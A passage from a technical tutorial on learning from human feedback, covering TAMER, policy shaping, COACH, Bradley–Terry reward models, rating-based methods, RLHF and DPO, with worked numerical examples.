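Knox and Stone tested this on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. They used models of the signals that 19 people had given in an earlier study, and trained new agents to maximise the predicted signals under different discount factors (γ). At γ = 1, the agents performed as badly as possible under all 19 models. They also collected more predicted praise per run than at γ = 0 under every model, so they were succeeding at the wrong objective. The five agents the researchers inspected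 were all driving in loops.

Those 19 people had trained agents that maximized only the next signal, and they might have given different signals to an agent that also took later ones into account. In a second experiment, 42 people therefore trained a simulated robot to cross a small maze while it used the discount factor (γ) being tested. Success again fell as γ rose. People adapted to robots with a high γ by giving more negative feedback, but 35 of the 42 learned reward functions still contained at least one loop with a positive total reward.

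A later study, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), removed the penalty for finishing. When the agent reached the goal, the program moved it back to the start and counted praise from the next run toward the same total. The rug robot would then get a point on every step by crossing the room repeatedly. At γ = 0.9, that is worth 10 points, compared with 5.26 for pacing. With this change, agents learned well even at γ = 0.99.

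Unlike short-sighted agents, far-sighted ones can learn where the goal is and find a new route if something blocks the old one. However, the method in the 2014 study recalculated the value of every maze cell about 40 times per step, which is impractical in a large environment. When the program concentrated its updates on states near the agent, performance dropped again.

### TAMER: predict the signal and choose the best

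Knox and Stone (2008) had already proposed a simpler way around the problem in *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A TAMER agent learns to predict how much the labeller will praise each action and takes the one with the highest prediction. It never adds up future signals, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0.

The first version relied on the labeller having time to judge each action before the next. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) extended it to faster tasks. The program repeats four operations:

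1. It adds up the signals that have arrived since the previous step. If the total is zero it learns nothing, because the labeller may be content or may have stopped watching.
2. It divides the credit for the signal among recent actions, according to how likely each is to be the one the labeller was judging.
3. It predicts the signal from those actions and the states in which the agent took them, and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
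4. It predicts the signal for every action available now and takes the one with the highest prediction.

The second operation allows for reaction time. In Mountain Car, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that the labeller's delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a signal arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because nobody could have reacted to it yet. The step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

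TAMER can ignore an action's later consequences because the labeller is supposed to have considered them already. The owner scolds the robot's first step towards the rug, knowing where it leads, so the robot doesn't need to work that out. The labeller also directs exploration. Each scolding lowers the predicted feedback for a bad action until another action has a higher prediction, and the agent then tries that action.

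Nine people trained agents to play Tetris this way, using one key for praise and another for blame. After two practice sessions, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines by the third game. The nearest comparable algorithm, which learned from the game's score, needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other algorithms eventually did far better, and one cleared 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought their agents could not improve further.

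On Mountain Car, 19 people trained agents that beat a standard algorithm, Sarsa, over the first five runs. A well-tuned Sarsa agent then caught up. The four people without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen. Knox and Stone concluded that people can train an agent to a decent standard quickly, but that learning from a written reward, if one exists, tends to work better in the long run.

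The original TAMER used a simple linear model, which does not work on raw images. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced that model with a neural network and tested the new version on the Atari game Bowling. Before anyone gave feedback, they trained part of the network to compress two game screens from 51,200 numbers to 100, so that only a much smaller network had to learn from the labeller. People gave a signal only about once every 25 steps, so the program also stored every signal and trained on it repeatedly.

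Nine people each spent 15 minutes training a Deep TAMER agent to play Bowling. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes, and six of the nine finished as better players than their trainers. Two leading reinforcement learning algorithms that learned from the game's score made no useful progress in the same time, and neither did the original TAMER with five other trainers. Bowling suits the method because the score arrives long after the decisions that earned it, but a person can see at once that the bowler is standing in the wrong place.

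### Policy shaping: count the signals as votes

TAMER treats a signal as a quantity to predict, so two quick presses mean more than one. Griffith and colleagues took a different approach in 2013 with policy shaping. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes this method as treating feedback as probabilistic evidence about the policy the labeller wants. Each signal counts as evidence that an action is right or wrong, with some chance that the labeller is mistaken.

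Suppose exactly one of two first steps is right, going round the rug or going straight across, and the robot has no initial preference. Let C be the chance that any one vote is correct. If going round has d more votes for it than against it, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is right:

P(right) = C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

With C = 0.8, one vote in favour gives a probability of 80%. Three votes in favour and none against give 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or 98.5%. Six in favour and four against give 94%, the same as two in favour and none against, because only the difference matters. If C is 0.5, the labeller is guessing and the probability stays at 50% however many votes there are.

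The result is a probability, so the agent can combine it with what it has learned from another source. If the robot's experience with a written reward gives the rug route a 70% chance of being right, three votes for going round bring the chance that going round is right to 96%. The agent never counts the votes as rewards, so they can't create a positive reward cycle.

SABL, a related method by Loftin and colleagues, also estimates how often a labeller gives explicit praise or blame. The program can then count silence as approval if the labeller criticises every mistake but rarely comments on success.

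### The same step can earn praise or blame

TAMER, policy shaping and SABL all assume that a labeller's opinion of an action doesn't depend on how the agent has been behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people recruited online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided some green squares. After every step, the labeller moved a slider between −50 and 50, which was marked with responses ranging from a mild electric shock and scolding to praise and treats.

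The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two runs, some people saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw a mediocre dog that avoided the squares but took a detour, and some saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third run, every dog took the detour. The table compares the scores for the first step of that run, which was the same for everyone.

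| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean score for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Mediocre | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded the detour when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. Scores after bad behaviour differed clearly from those after mediocre and good behaviour, but the latter two did not differ significantly from each other.

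The finding also suggests why labellers tend to give less feedback as training goes on. They may be getting tired, but they may also see no need to keep praising what the agent now does reliably. Knox and Stone had already noted in 2008 that people raise their standards as an agent improves, and designed TAMER to give recent signals more weight. This helps the model keep up with changing standards, but it still treats the size of each signal as a direct measure of how good the behaviour was.

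### COACH: treat the signal as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's signals resemble an action's advantage over the agent's current average, rather than a fixed opinion of the action. In the rug robot example, the owner's reward gives the short path a return of 0, the long path a return of 4, and a third path that clips one cell of the rug a return of 2. The third path has an advantage of +2 when the robot always takes the short path, and −2 once it always takes the long path. An owner who scored by advantage would praise the third path early in training and scold it later, as people did with the dog.

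Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH, uses each signal to adjust the policy directly, without fitting a model of the labeller. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy π, and f is the signal for taking action a in state s, the update is:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that most increases the probability of the action. Praise moves θ in that direction, blame moves it in the opposite direction, and silence leaves it unchanged. The learning rate α scales the change. Dividing by the action's current probability compensates for the agent trying unlikely actions less often.

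Suppose the robot chooses the long path with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise takes the short one. At θ = 0 it picks each half the time, so its average return is 2 and the long path has an advantage of +2. If the owner gives +2 and α is 0.5, θ rises by 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability of the long path rises to 62%. The advantage then falls to about 1.5, and it reaches 0.4 when the robot takes the long path 90% of the time, so the owner's feedback for the long path shrinks as the robot learns.

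If the signals equal the advantage on average, COACH converges to a policy that no small change would improve. The dog experiment only partly supports this assumption. A detour that the dog takes every time has an advantage of zero, but people gave it −18.3. They may have been judging the dog against the task they had been told to teach as well as against its past behaviour.

To use COACH in real time, the researchers had to account for delayed feedback and long sequences of actions. They put the typical delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds and credited each signal to what the agent was doing about 0.2 seconds earlier. They also kept an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions in which older ones count for less. Ordinary signals of +1 and −1 used a trace that lost half its weight in about half a second. The labeller could reward a whole sequence with a special signal of +4, which used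 a trace that took almost four minutes to lose half its weight.

One of the researchers used this version to train a small wheeled robot that used camera images to choose an action every 33 milliseconds. It learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including following a ball and backing away from it. To teach the robot to approach a cylinder, the labeller first taught it to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave feedback of +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

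TAMER learned the three simplest behaviours but failed at the two that the labeller built up from parts. It tended to forget old behaviours when it learned new ones, and the researchers constructed a case to show why. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still near the ball, then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when they rewarded it once for doing so, it drove forwards. The single reward was smaller than the signal TAMER had predicted, so TAMER lowered its prediction for staying still until it fell below the one for driving. Under COACH, any praise makes the action more likely. The comparison helps explain this failure, but its only labeller had helped design COACH, so it provides little evidence of how often ordinary users would have the same trouble.

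In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) adapted COACH to neural networks. Their agents learned tasks in Minecraft from raw images, with 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. In theory, the agent should pick actions at random according to its policy, but this made its behaviour too erratic for people to judge. The researchers had it take its most probable action instead, accepting a looser fit with the theory.

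### When COACH fails

A labeller might not score actions by their advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can settle on a poor policy if the labeller instead reports the immediate reward of each step, or gives 1 for the right action and 0 for any other. In both cases, this happens because COACH ignores the discount factor and behaves as if γ were 1.

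In the paper's example, an agent can go left to collect 4 points and then 10, or go right to collect 10 at once. Going left is worth 4 + 10γ, where γ is the task's discount factor, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. If γ is 0.5, going left is worth 9 and going right 10, but COACH learns to go left when the labeller reports immediate rewards. The paper's summary also criticizes COACH under advantage feedback, although its detailed analysis accepts the original argument that COACH should converge in that case.

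Shah and colleagues' variant, episodic COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γ^t and credits each signal to all the earlier actions in the run. If the signals are immediate rewards, each action therefore gets credit for everything that follows it, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If the signals are advantages, those of later actions average out to zero, leaving only the action's own signal. Shah and colleagues proved that the variant converges under all three kinds of feedback, though possibly to a policy that is only locally optimal. In a grid world with computer-generated signals, it did well with all three, while TAMER did badly with immediate rewards and had some difficulty with advantages.

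The proofs require perfectly consistent feedback, which people don't give. The proof for right-or-wrong feedback also assumes that the signals continue forever. The pacing robot received this kind of feedback, with 1 for each correct step and 0 for each step back. If the run and the praise end when the robot reaches the far side of the room, pacing still gives a higher return than crossing at γ = 0.9. To prevent this, a labeller would have to keep approving after the robot arrived, or the program would have to restart the task, as Knox and Stone did.

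The methods differ mainly in what they take a signal to mean:

| Method | What praise means | What goes wrong if it means something else |
|---|---|---|
| Signal as reward | This step adds to the total the agent should maximise | The agent circles through praised steps |
| TAMER and Deep TAMER | This action is good, taking its consequences into account | Fainter praise for a familiar action can make the agent abandon it |
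| Policy shaping | This action is probably the right one | Praise for a mere improvement counts as a vote for a mediocre action |
| COACH | This action is better than what the agent usually does | The agent may ignore the discount factor |
| Episodic COACH | Any of three consistent meanings | People who change their meaning during training fall outside the proofs |

### Adding praise to a written reward

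When a task already has a usable reward function, human signals can speed up learning from it. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight ways to do this on Mountain Car. They took TAMER models trained by two people, one of typical skill and one the best of 19, and used each to guide a Sarsa agent learning from the hand-written reward.

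The most effective method added the predicted human signal to the agent's estimate of each action's value, but only when the agent chose an action. The agent learned those estimates from the written reward alone. The weight on the human signal shrank by 2% after each run, falling to about 13% of its starting value after 100 runs. Letting the TAMER model pick some of the actions, with a probability that shrank in the same way, worked almost as well. Adding the predicted signal to the reward also helped when the signal's weight faded. Methods that changed the inputs to the agent's value estimates, or gave the agent an extra action, did worst.

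Several of the successful combinations ended up performing better than Sarsa alone, even when Sarsa had twice as many runs. The study covers one simple task, and the researchers report each method at its best setting, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. They also found little benefit from using the signals to judge how good a situation was, rather than which action to take in it. People seem to have been comparing actions, although training with TAMER may have encouraged them to.

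The human influence fades so that the best policy remains the one the written reward defines. This is sensible if the written reward is right, since human signals can help the agent learn faster. But if the written reward is wrong, they correct the agent's behavior only temporarily. An owner could steer the rug robot around the rug for the first hundred runs, but as the weight on the owner's signals shrank, the robot would go back to crossing the rug because the written reward favors that route.

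### Where live signals still have a use

Live feedback is most useful when an agent can't practise for long. Warnell and colleagues point out that Christiano and colleagues' comparison method needed around 10 million simulator steps to train, whereas Deep TAMER needed a few thousand and ran on an ordinary laptop. A physical robot learning in its owner's home has no such simulator, and the owner can see the effect of their feedback within seconds.

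*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explores using the labeller's facial expressions, instead of key presses, as the input to TAMER. It also describes earlier work in which a simulated prosthetic arm learned its control policy from human signals alone. Someone wearing a real prosthetic arm would be well placed to judge each movement but might struggle to write a reward function for it.

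The main drawback is that training requires the labeller's continuous attention. Researchers who trained a chatroom agent on its users' reactions reported difficulties as the feedback dwindled. Chatbot companies still collect single-number ratings in 2026 through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but users can rate a finished reply whenever they like. Recent research, such as Baur and colleagues (2026), also tends to use scalar answers to infer a reward rather than to change the policy directly. The learned reward can then be used to continue training the agent after the labeller has left.

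## How do comparisons and ratings become a reward function?

A program has to turn answers such as "the left clip was better" into a reward for every step so that it can keep training the agent after the labeller has left. Most programs that learn from comparisons use the two-option case of the choice formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. These programs search for the reward function that makes the labeller's answers most likely.

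### From a choice to a loss

Suppose the learned reward gives two segments the predicted returns G₁ and G₂. The model assumes that the labeller judges each return with some random error and picks the segment that seems better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the chance of picking the first segment is:

P(1) = exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂)))

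Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp(G₁) gives the second, so only the difference between the returns matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. Kaufmann and colleagues list alternatives such as the Thurstone model, which uses a different distribution of errors. These models usually assume that people compare returns, which some researchers dispute.

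If the predicted returns are 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted chance that the labeller prefers the first segment is 82%. The program scores this prediction with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer. The loss is −ln 0.818 = 0.20 if the labeller picks the first segment and −ln 0.182 = 1.70 if the labeller picks the second.

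For a tie, the program averages the two losses, which gives 0.95 here. This average is lowest, at 0.69, when the two predicted returns are equal. Researchers still use this method. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) fits its rewards with the same model and loss, and adds a separate weight for ties.

The program adds up the losses for all the answers and adjusts the reward model to reduce the total. If the labeller judged the same pair 100 times and picked the first segment 82 times, the total would be lowest at a difference of about 1.5. If the labeller picked it all 100 times, the total would keep falling however large the difference grew. Programs therefore often add a regularisation penalty, which discourages extreme values in the network.

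### How one answer reaches every step

A clip's return is the sum of the rewards for its steps, so each answer changes the reward of every step in both clips. The program raises the rewards in the preferred clip and lowers those in the rejected clip, all by the same amount. That amount is proportional to the probability the model gave to the answer the labeller did not choose. In the example above, that probability is 0.18 if the labeller agrees with the prediction and 0.82 if the labeller disagrees, so surprising answers cause bigger changes.

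Suppose the rug robot's reward model stores one number for each surface the robot can step on: boards, tiles and rug. The owner minds only when it steps on the rug. Every clip shows four steps, and the program adjusts these numbers once after each answer, with a learning rate of 0.5.

| Owner's answer | Boards | Tiles | Rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prefers 4 boards to 2 tiles and 2 rug cells | 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
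| Prefers 2 boards and 2 tiles to 2 boards and 2 rug cells | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Calls it a tie between 4 boards, and 2 boards and 2 tiles | 0.62 | 0.38 | −1.00 |

The first answer lowers the rewards for the tiles and the rug equally, because both appeared in the rejected clip. The second answer separates their rewards. The boards appear equally often in both clips of that second comparison, so their reward doesn't change. The tie then brings the rewards for the boards and tiles closer together. A neural network makes the same kind of adjustments across thousands of clips, but it also generalises, so an answer about one clip changes the rewards of similar steps elsewhere.

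Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) prove in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* that an algorithm can learn from just one comparison of two complete runs per round. In each round, their algorithm runs two policies from the same starting state and learns only which run the labeller preferred, not how much better it was or which steps made the difference. The average gap between the algorithm's policies and the best policy still shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. The proof assumes that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and that rewards and movements vary smoothly from one situation to the next. Learning is harder when the two returns are far apart, because a change in the reward then barely changes the labeller's answers.

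### What comparisons leave open

The three rewards in each row of the table add up to zero because they started at zero and comparisons between clips of equal length cannot change their total. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step would not change any of the predictions.

This constant is harmless if every run has the same length, but the rug robot's runs differ in length. Under the owner's reward, the short path returns 0 and the long path returns 4. If the learned reward is 3 points too low at every step, the 4-step short path returns −12 and the 6-step long path returns −14, so the robot takes the short path across the rug. Comparing clips of different lengths would expose the error.

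Some other changes to the reward don't affect comparisons of complete runs. Suppose a learned reward gives the robot 5 extra points for stepping onto the tiles and takes away 5 for stepping off. These points cancel out in any run that starts and ends off the tiles. Researchers call this potential shaping, and it never changes which policy is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited comparisons of complete runs, answered as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, determine the reward except for potential shaping and the rewards of steps the agent can never reach.

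If the labeller also compares clips of every possible length, only the rewards of impossible steps remain undetermined. For example, a clip that ends on the tiles would reveal the 5 extra points. Impossible steps matter if the owner moves the robot to a room where they become possible, because the labeller's comparisons in the first room don't constrain the rewards of those steps.

A labeller who never makes mistakes always picks the better clip, whether it is better by 2 points or by 200, so the answers show only the order of the clips. An agent facing chance outcomes also needs to know how large the differences are. For example, knowing that A beats B and B beats C doesn't settle whether B is better than a coin toss between A and C. A labeller who errs as the Bradley–Terry model predicts provides this information, because mistakes are more frequent when the clips are closer in value.

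Skalse and colleagues caution that this result depends on unlimited data and on the exact form of the errors. With a few thousand answers from real people, the order of the learned returns is therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. The overall scale is also arbitrary, because doubling every reward and halving the rationality coefficient β gives the same probabilities. Most programs set β to 1.

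### Comparisons train robots and game players

Christiano and colleagues were the first to make this method work for large neural networks on difficult tasks. They trained the agent, questioned labellers and fitted the learned reward all at the same time, so the reward kept changing as the agent learned. They therefore chose algorithms that adjust the policy directly, which tend to cope well with such changes. The labellers watched pairs of clips lasting 1 to 2 seconds and pressed a key for left, right, tie or "can't tell". The program discarded the "can't tell" answers. Labellers were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen", whatever had led up to it. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs. By using short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons for less than 10 times the human work.

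The system trained an ensemble of reward models, usually three networks, each on a different random sample of the answers. It put their outputs on the same scale and averaged them to get the reward. When selecting pairs for people to compare, it gave priority to those on which the networks' predictions differed.

The researchers also assumed that labellers answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is. This changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9 × P + 0.05. Under the plain model, if one clip's return is 10 points higher and the labeller presses the wrong key, the loss is 10. With the adjustment it is 3, so a single mistake distorts the learned reward less.

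The team removed other clues about the task so that the agents learned only from the answers. They covered the score display in the Atari games. They also stopped runs from ending early when a robot fell over, because the agent could have learned from an early ending that falling was bad. Without early endings, every run lasted equally long, so the undetectable constant didn't matter.

The first experiments covered eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a two-legged body walk. The researchers hid each task's written reward from the agents and used it only to measure the results. With 700 answers, the agents nearly matched others trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, a human answer was between 50% and 100% as useful as an error-free computer-generated one. But on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, human answers did better than computer-generated ones. The labellers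 were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this taught it more effectively than the similar bonus in the written reward. With 1,400 computer-generated answers, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, possibly because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success.

The Atari games were harder. Labellers answered 5,500 questions for each of seven games, and the results varied:

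- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 computer-generated answers were enough to match or nearly match training on the true score.
- In Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on computer-generated answers got close to that level but learned more slowly.
- In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never caught up.
- In Enduro, agents trained on human answers beat a standard algorithm that learned from the score. Random exploration rarely gets a car past its rivals, but people preferred clips that showed any progress towards overtaking.
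- In Qbert, agents trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

On most of the games, human answers were about as useful as computer-generated ones or slightly less useful. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human answers were sometimes less useful because labellers made mistakes, disagreed with each other and worked at an uneven pace, which left some stages of training with few answers. Each human result comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers answered the questions for two of the robot tasks, so small differences between tasks mean little.

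In the final experiments, the researchers taught behaviours for which no written reward existed. They taught the backflip, and also used 800 answers to teach a simulated two-legged runner to move forward on one leg. They answered the questions themselves and could judge success only by watching. The experiments show that the method can teach new behaviour within an hour, but not how well it would have worked for someone who knew less about what the system needed.

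### Clips, frames and fresh answers

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered, training new agents with computer-generated answers. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames instead of clips made performance much worse for the same number of answers. A still image of a robot in mid-stride doesn't show whether it is about to fall.

Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. Labellers needed a moment to work out what was happening in any clip, however short, and for longer clips their time grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which this proportional relationship held, because with very short clips labellers would have spent most of their effort getting oriented.

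The timing of the questions also mattered. Asking them all at the start led to the endless Pong rallies. For the robot tasks, the full system asked a quarter of its questions before training and the rest during training, at a decreasing rate. In the Atari games, it kept only the latest 3,000 answers so that new ones would have enough influence.

### Rankings of several options

A labeller can also put several clips in order. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best option, then the best of those that remain, and so on.

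The owner's reward gives the rug robot's long path a return of 4, the path that clips the rug 2, and the short path 0. The chance of picking the long path first is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e⁰), or 87%. The chance of then picking the clipping path over the short one is e² / (e² + e⁰), or 88%. The probability of the complete ranking is the product, 76%, and the loss is −ln 0.76, or 0.27. With two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

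A ranking of five clips gives the order of ten pairs. The Plackett–Luce model of rankings assumes that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the list. This may not hold for a tired labeller who chooses the best and worst clips carefully and orders the middle ones almost at random. Kaufmann and colleagues describe work by Myers and colleagues that fits a mixture of Plackett–Luce models to rankings from several people, so that the program can represent groups with different preferences instead of averaging them.

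### Why scores drift

Ratings can show that all the options are bad, which comparisons and rankings cannot. The simplest way to learn from ratings is regression. The program treats the labeller's score as a measurement of the clip's return and minimises the squared difference between the score and the predicted return. For example, a score of 4 and a predicted return of 2.5 give a loss of 1.5², or 2.25.

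Regression can work poorly even when the scores are perfect. In another test, Christiano and colleagues gave the program the true total reward of each clip instead of comparisons. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better. The researchers think the rewards varied too much in size for regression to fit them easily, whereas comparisons smooth out these differences. In the Atari games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

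Human scores add a further problem because people use the same scale differently. Suppose a strict labeller scores three clips 1, 2 and 3, and a lenient labeller scores the same clips 3, 4 and 5. They agree on the order. But if the program has only the strict labeller's score for the best clip and only the lenient labeller's score for the worst, both scores are 3, and it treats the two clips as equally good.

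Such differences are large in practice. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected aesthetic judgements on a scale from 1 to 5. Raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. People agreed modestly more when they compared pairs. The correlation between one person's ranking and the group's was between 0.78 and 0.92 for comparisons and between 0.71 and 0.87 for scores. Raters also differed in how they made comparisons, since some never declared a tie and others did so in a quarter of cases.

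One person's scale can also shift over time, because labellers get tired and raise their standards as the agent improves. The same clip may get a 4 in the first session and a 2 in the third, but a labeller comparing two clips judges both by the same standard.

Averaging several people's scores helps. *Aligning Human Sense* (2026), which trains reward models for generated video, starts with such averages and then applies a further calibration step. It also warns that comparisons don't eliminate the problem of disagreement, because noisy labels can reverse the order of a pair and distort training.

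When people give both comparisons and ratings, the two often conflict. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which preferences inferred from ratings differed significantly from those in rankings, for both people and AI systems. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) found such conflicts in data for robot reward models and proposed adjusting the scores until none contradicts a comparison. For example, if a labeller scores two clips 3 and 4 but prefers the first when comparing them, the method could set both scores to 3.5. This treats the comparison as more reliable than the scores, so a mistaken comparison would erase a correct difference between them.

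### Learning from categories and their order

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats ratings as categories, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", rather than as exact measurements. The program rescales the predicted returns to between 0 and 1 and divides this range into one band per category. It then calculates the probability that the labeller will put a clip in each category. This probability is highest for the category whose band contains the clip's predicted return. The program trains the reward model with a cross-entropy loss on these probabilities.

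The program sets the band of predicted returns for each rating according to how often the labeller gives that rating. If a labeller calls 6 out of 10 clips bad, the "bad" band ends between the sixth and seventh lowest predicted returns. A strict labeller therefore gets a wider "bad" band than a lenient one.

White and colleagues tested the method with 20 people, who each spent 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing them. The agents learned about as well from ratings as from comparisons, or better. People gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, but each comparison covered two clips, so they got through more clips when comparing. In a separate test, in which one of the researchers gave all the ratings, scales with three to seven categories worked better than those with two or eight.

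The bands have a drawback. The loss pushes all the clips in a category towards the middle of its band, even though some "good" clips are better than others. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, avoid this with a method called R4, which uses only the order of the categories. It repeats four operations:

1. It picks one clip at random from each category.
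2. It predicts the return of each clip.
3. It ranks the clips by predicted return, with 0 for the lowest.
4. It takes the average squared difference between the clips' ranks and their categories, and adjusts the reward model to reduce it.

If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, and the loss is their mean, 0.67. Ordinary ranks don't work for training because a small change in the reward usually doesn't change them. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which shift slightly whenever a predicted return changes. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and the soft ranks might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

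R4 needs no boundaries, so labellers can add or merge categories as they go. They can make fine distinctions between poor clips early in training, and the program can merge those categories into a single low one once the agent improves. This helps when standards shift, but the method still relies on clips in a higher category being better on average. Kharyal and colleagues prove that if the ratings contain no errors, the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that agree with the order of the ratings. If the ratings are noisy, the method can still recover the right order if better clips get higher ratings on average.

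In simulations with computer-generated ratings, R4 reached higher final returns on four of six tasks than all four rival methods, three of which learned from comparisons. The researchers then asked 8 people to rate clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a hopping robot, or both. The participants chose their own scales of 4 to 12 categories, and the program learned a separate reward from 100 of each person's ratings. With the hopping robot, R4's agents achieved an average return of 1,410, compared with 724 for the method of White and colleagues. With the arm, they scored −27.7 compared with −44.6, where higher is better. The five participants who filled in a workload survey rated the task's effort at about 2 out of 7.

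The human study supports R4 over the earlier rating method but doesn't show whether ratings or comparisons work better, because no participant made comparisons. It also provides little evidence about drift. Each reward came from one person's ratings in a session of about an hour, so the study didn't test combining ratings from different people or different days. Seven of the eight participants had a background in computing.

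### From clips to chatbot replies

Language model developers adopted the comparison method with few changes. The policy is the language model, which chooses each word given a prompt and the words so far, and the labeller compares two complete responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual three stages.

Developers first train the language model to imitate good examples. They then have it write pairs of responses, ask people which is better, and fit a reward model to the answers with the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with a final layer that outputs a single number. Unlike the robots' reward models, which score each step, it gives the whole response one score.

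In the third stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to earn a high score without drifting far from the first-stage model, known as the reference model. For a response y to a prompt x, the quantity to maximise on average is:

r(x, y) − λ × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here r is the learned reward, π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives this response, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model. The second term penalizes the model for making responses much more likely than they were under the reference model. This keeps the model's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Most papers call it β, but it is unrelated to the labeller's rationality.

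### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, starts from a known result about the policy that maximises the expression above:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

The best policy increases the reference model's probabilities for high-reward responses. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1.5, the best policy gives the higher-reward response 82% of their combined probability when λ is 1 and 95% when λ is 0.5.

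Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. DPO gets round this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = λ × ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ × ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), which cancels out. The difference then depends only on the probabilities of the two responses under the two models. A developer can therefore put these probabilities into the usual loss and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

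At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference, so it gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the probability of the preferred response from 1% to 2% and lowers that of the rejected one from 1% to 0.5%. With λ at 1, the difference in implied reward is ln 2 + ln 2 = 1.39. The predicted chance that the labeller prefers the first response rises to 80%, and the loss falls to 0.22. DPO makes larger adjustments for pairs that the model currently puts in the wrong order. When the researchers left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

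In tests on summaries of forum posts, the language model GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for summaries from standard training with a reward model. When human judges compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO training as much simpler and more stable.

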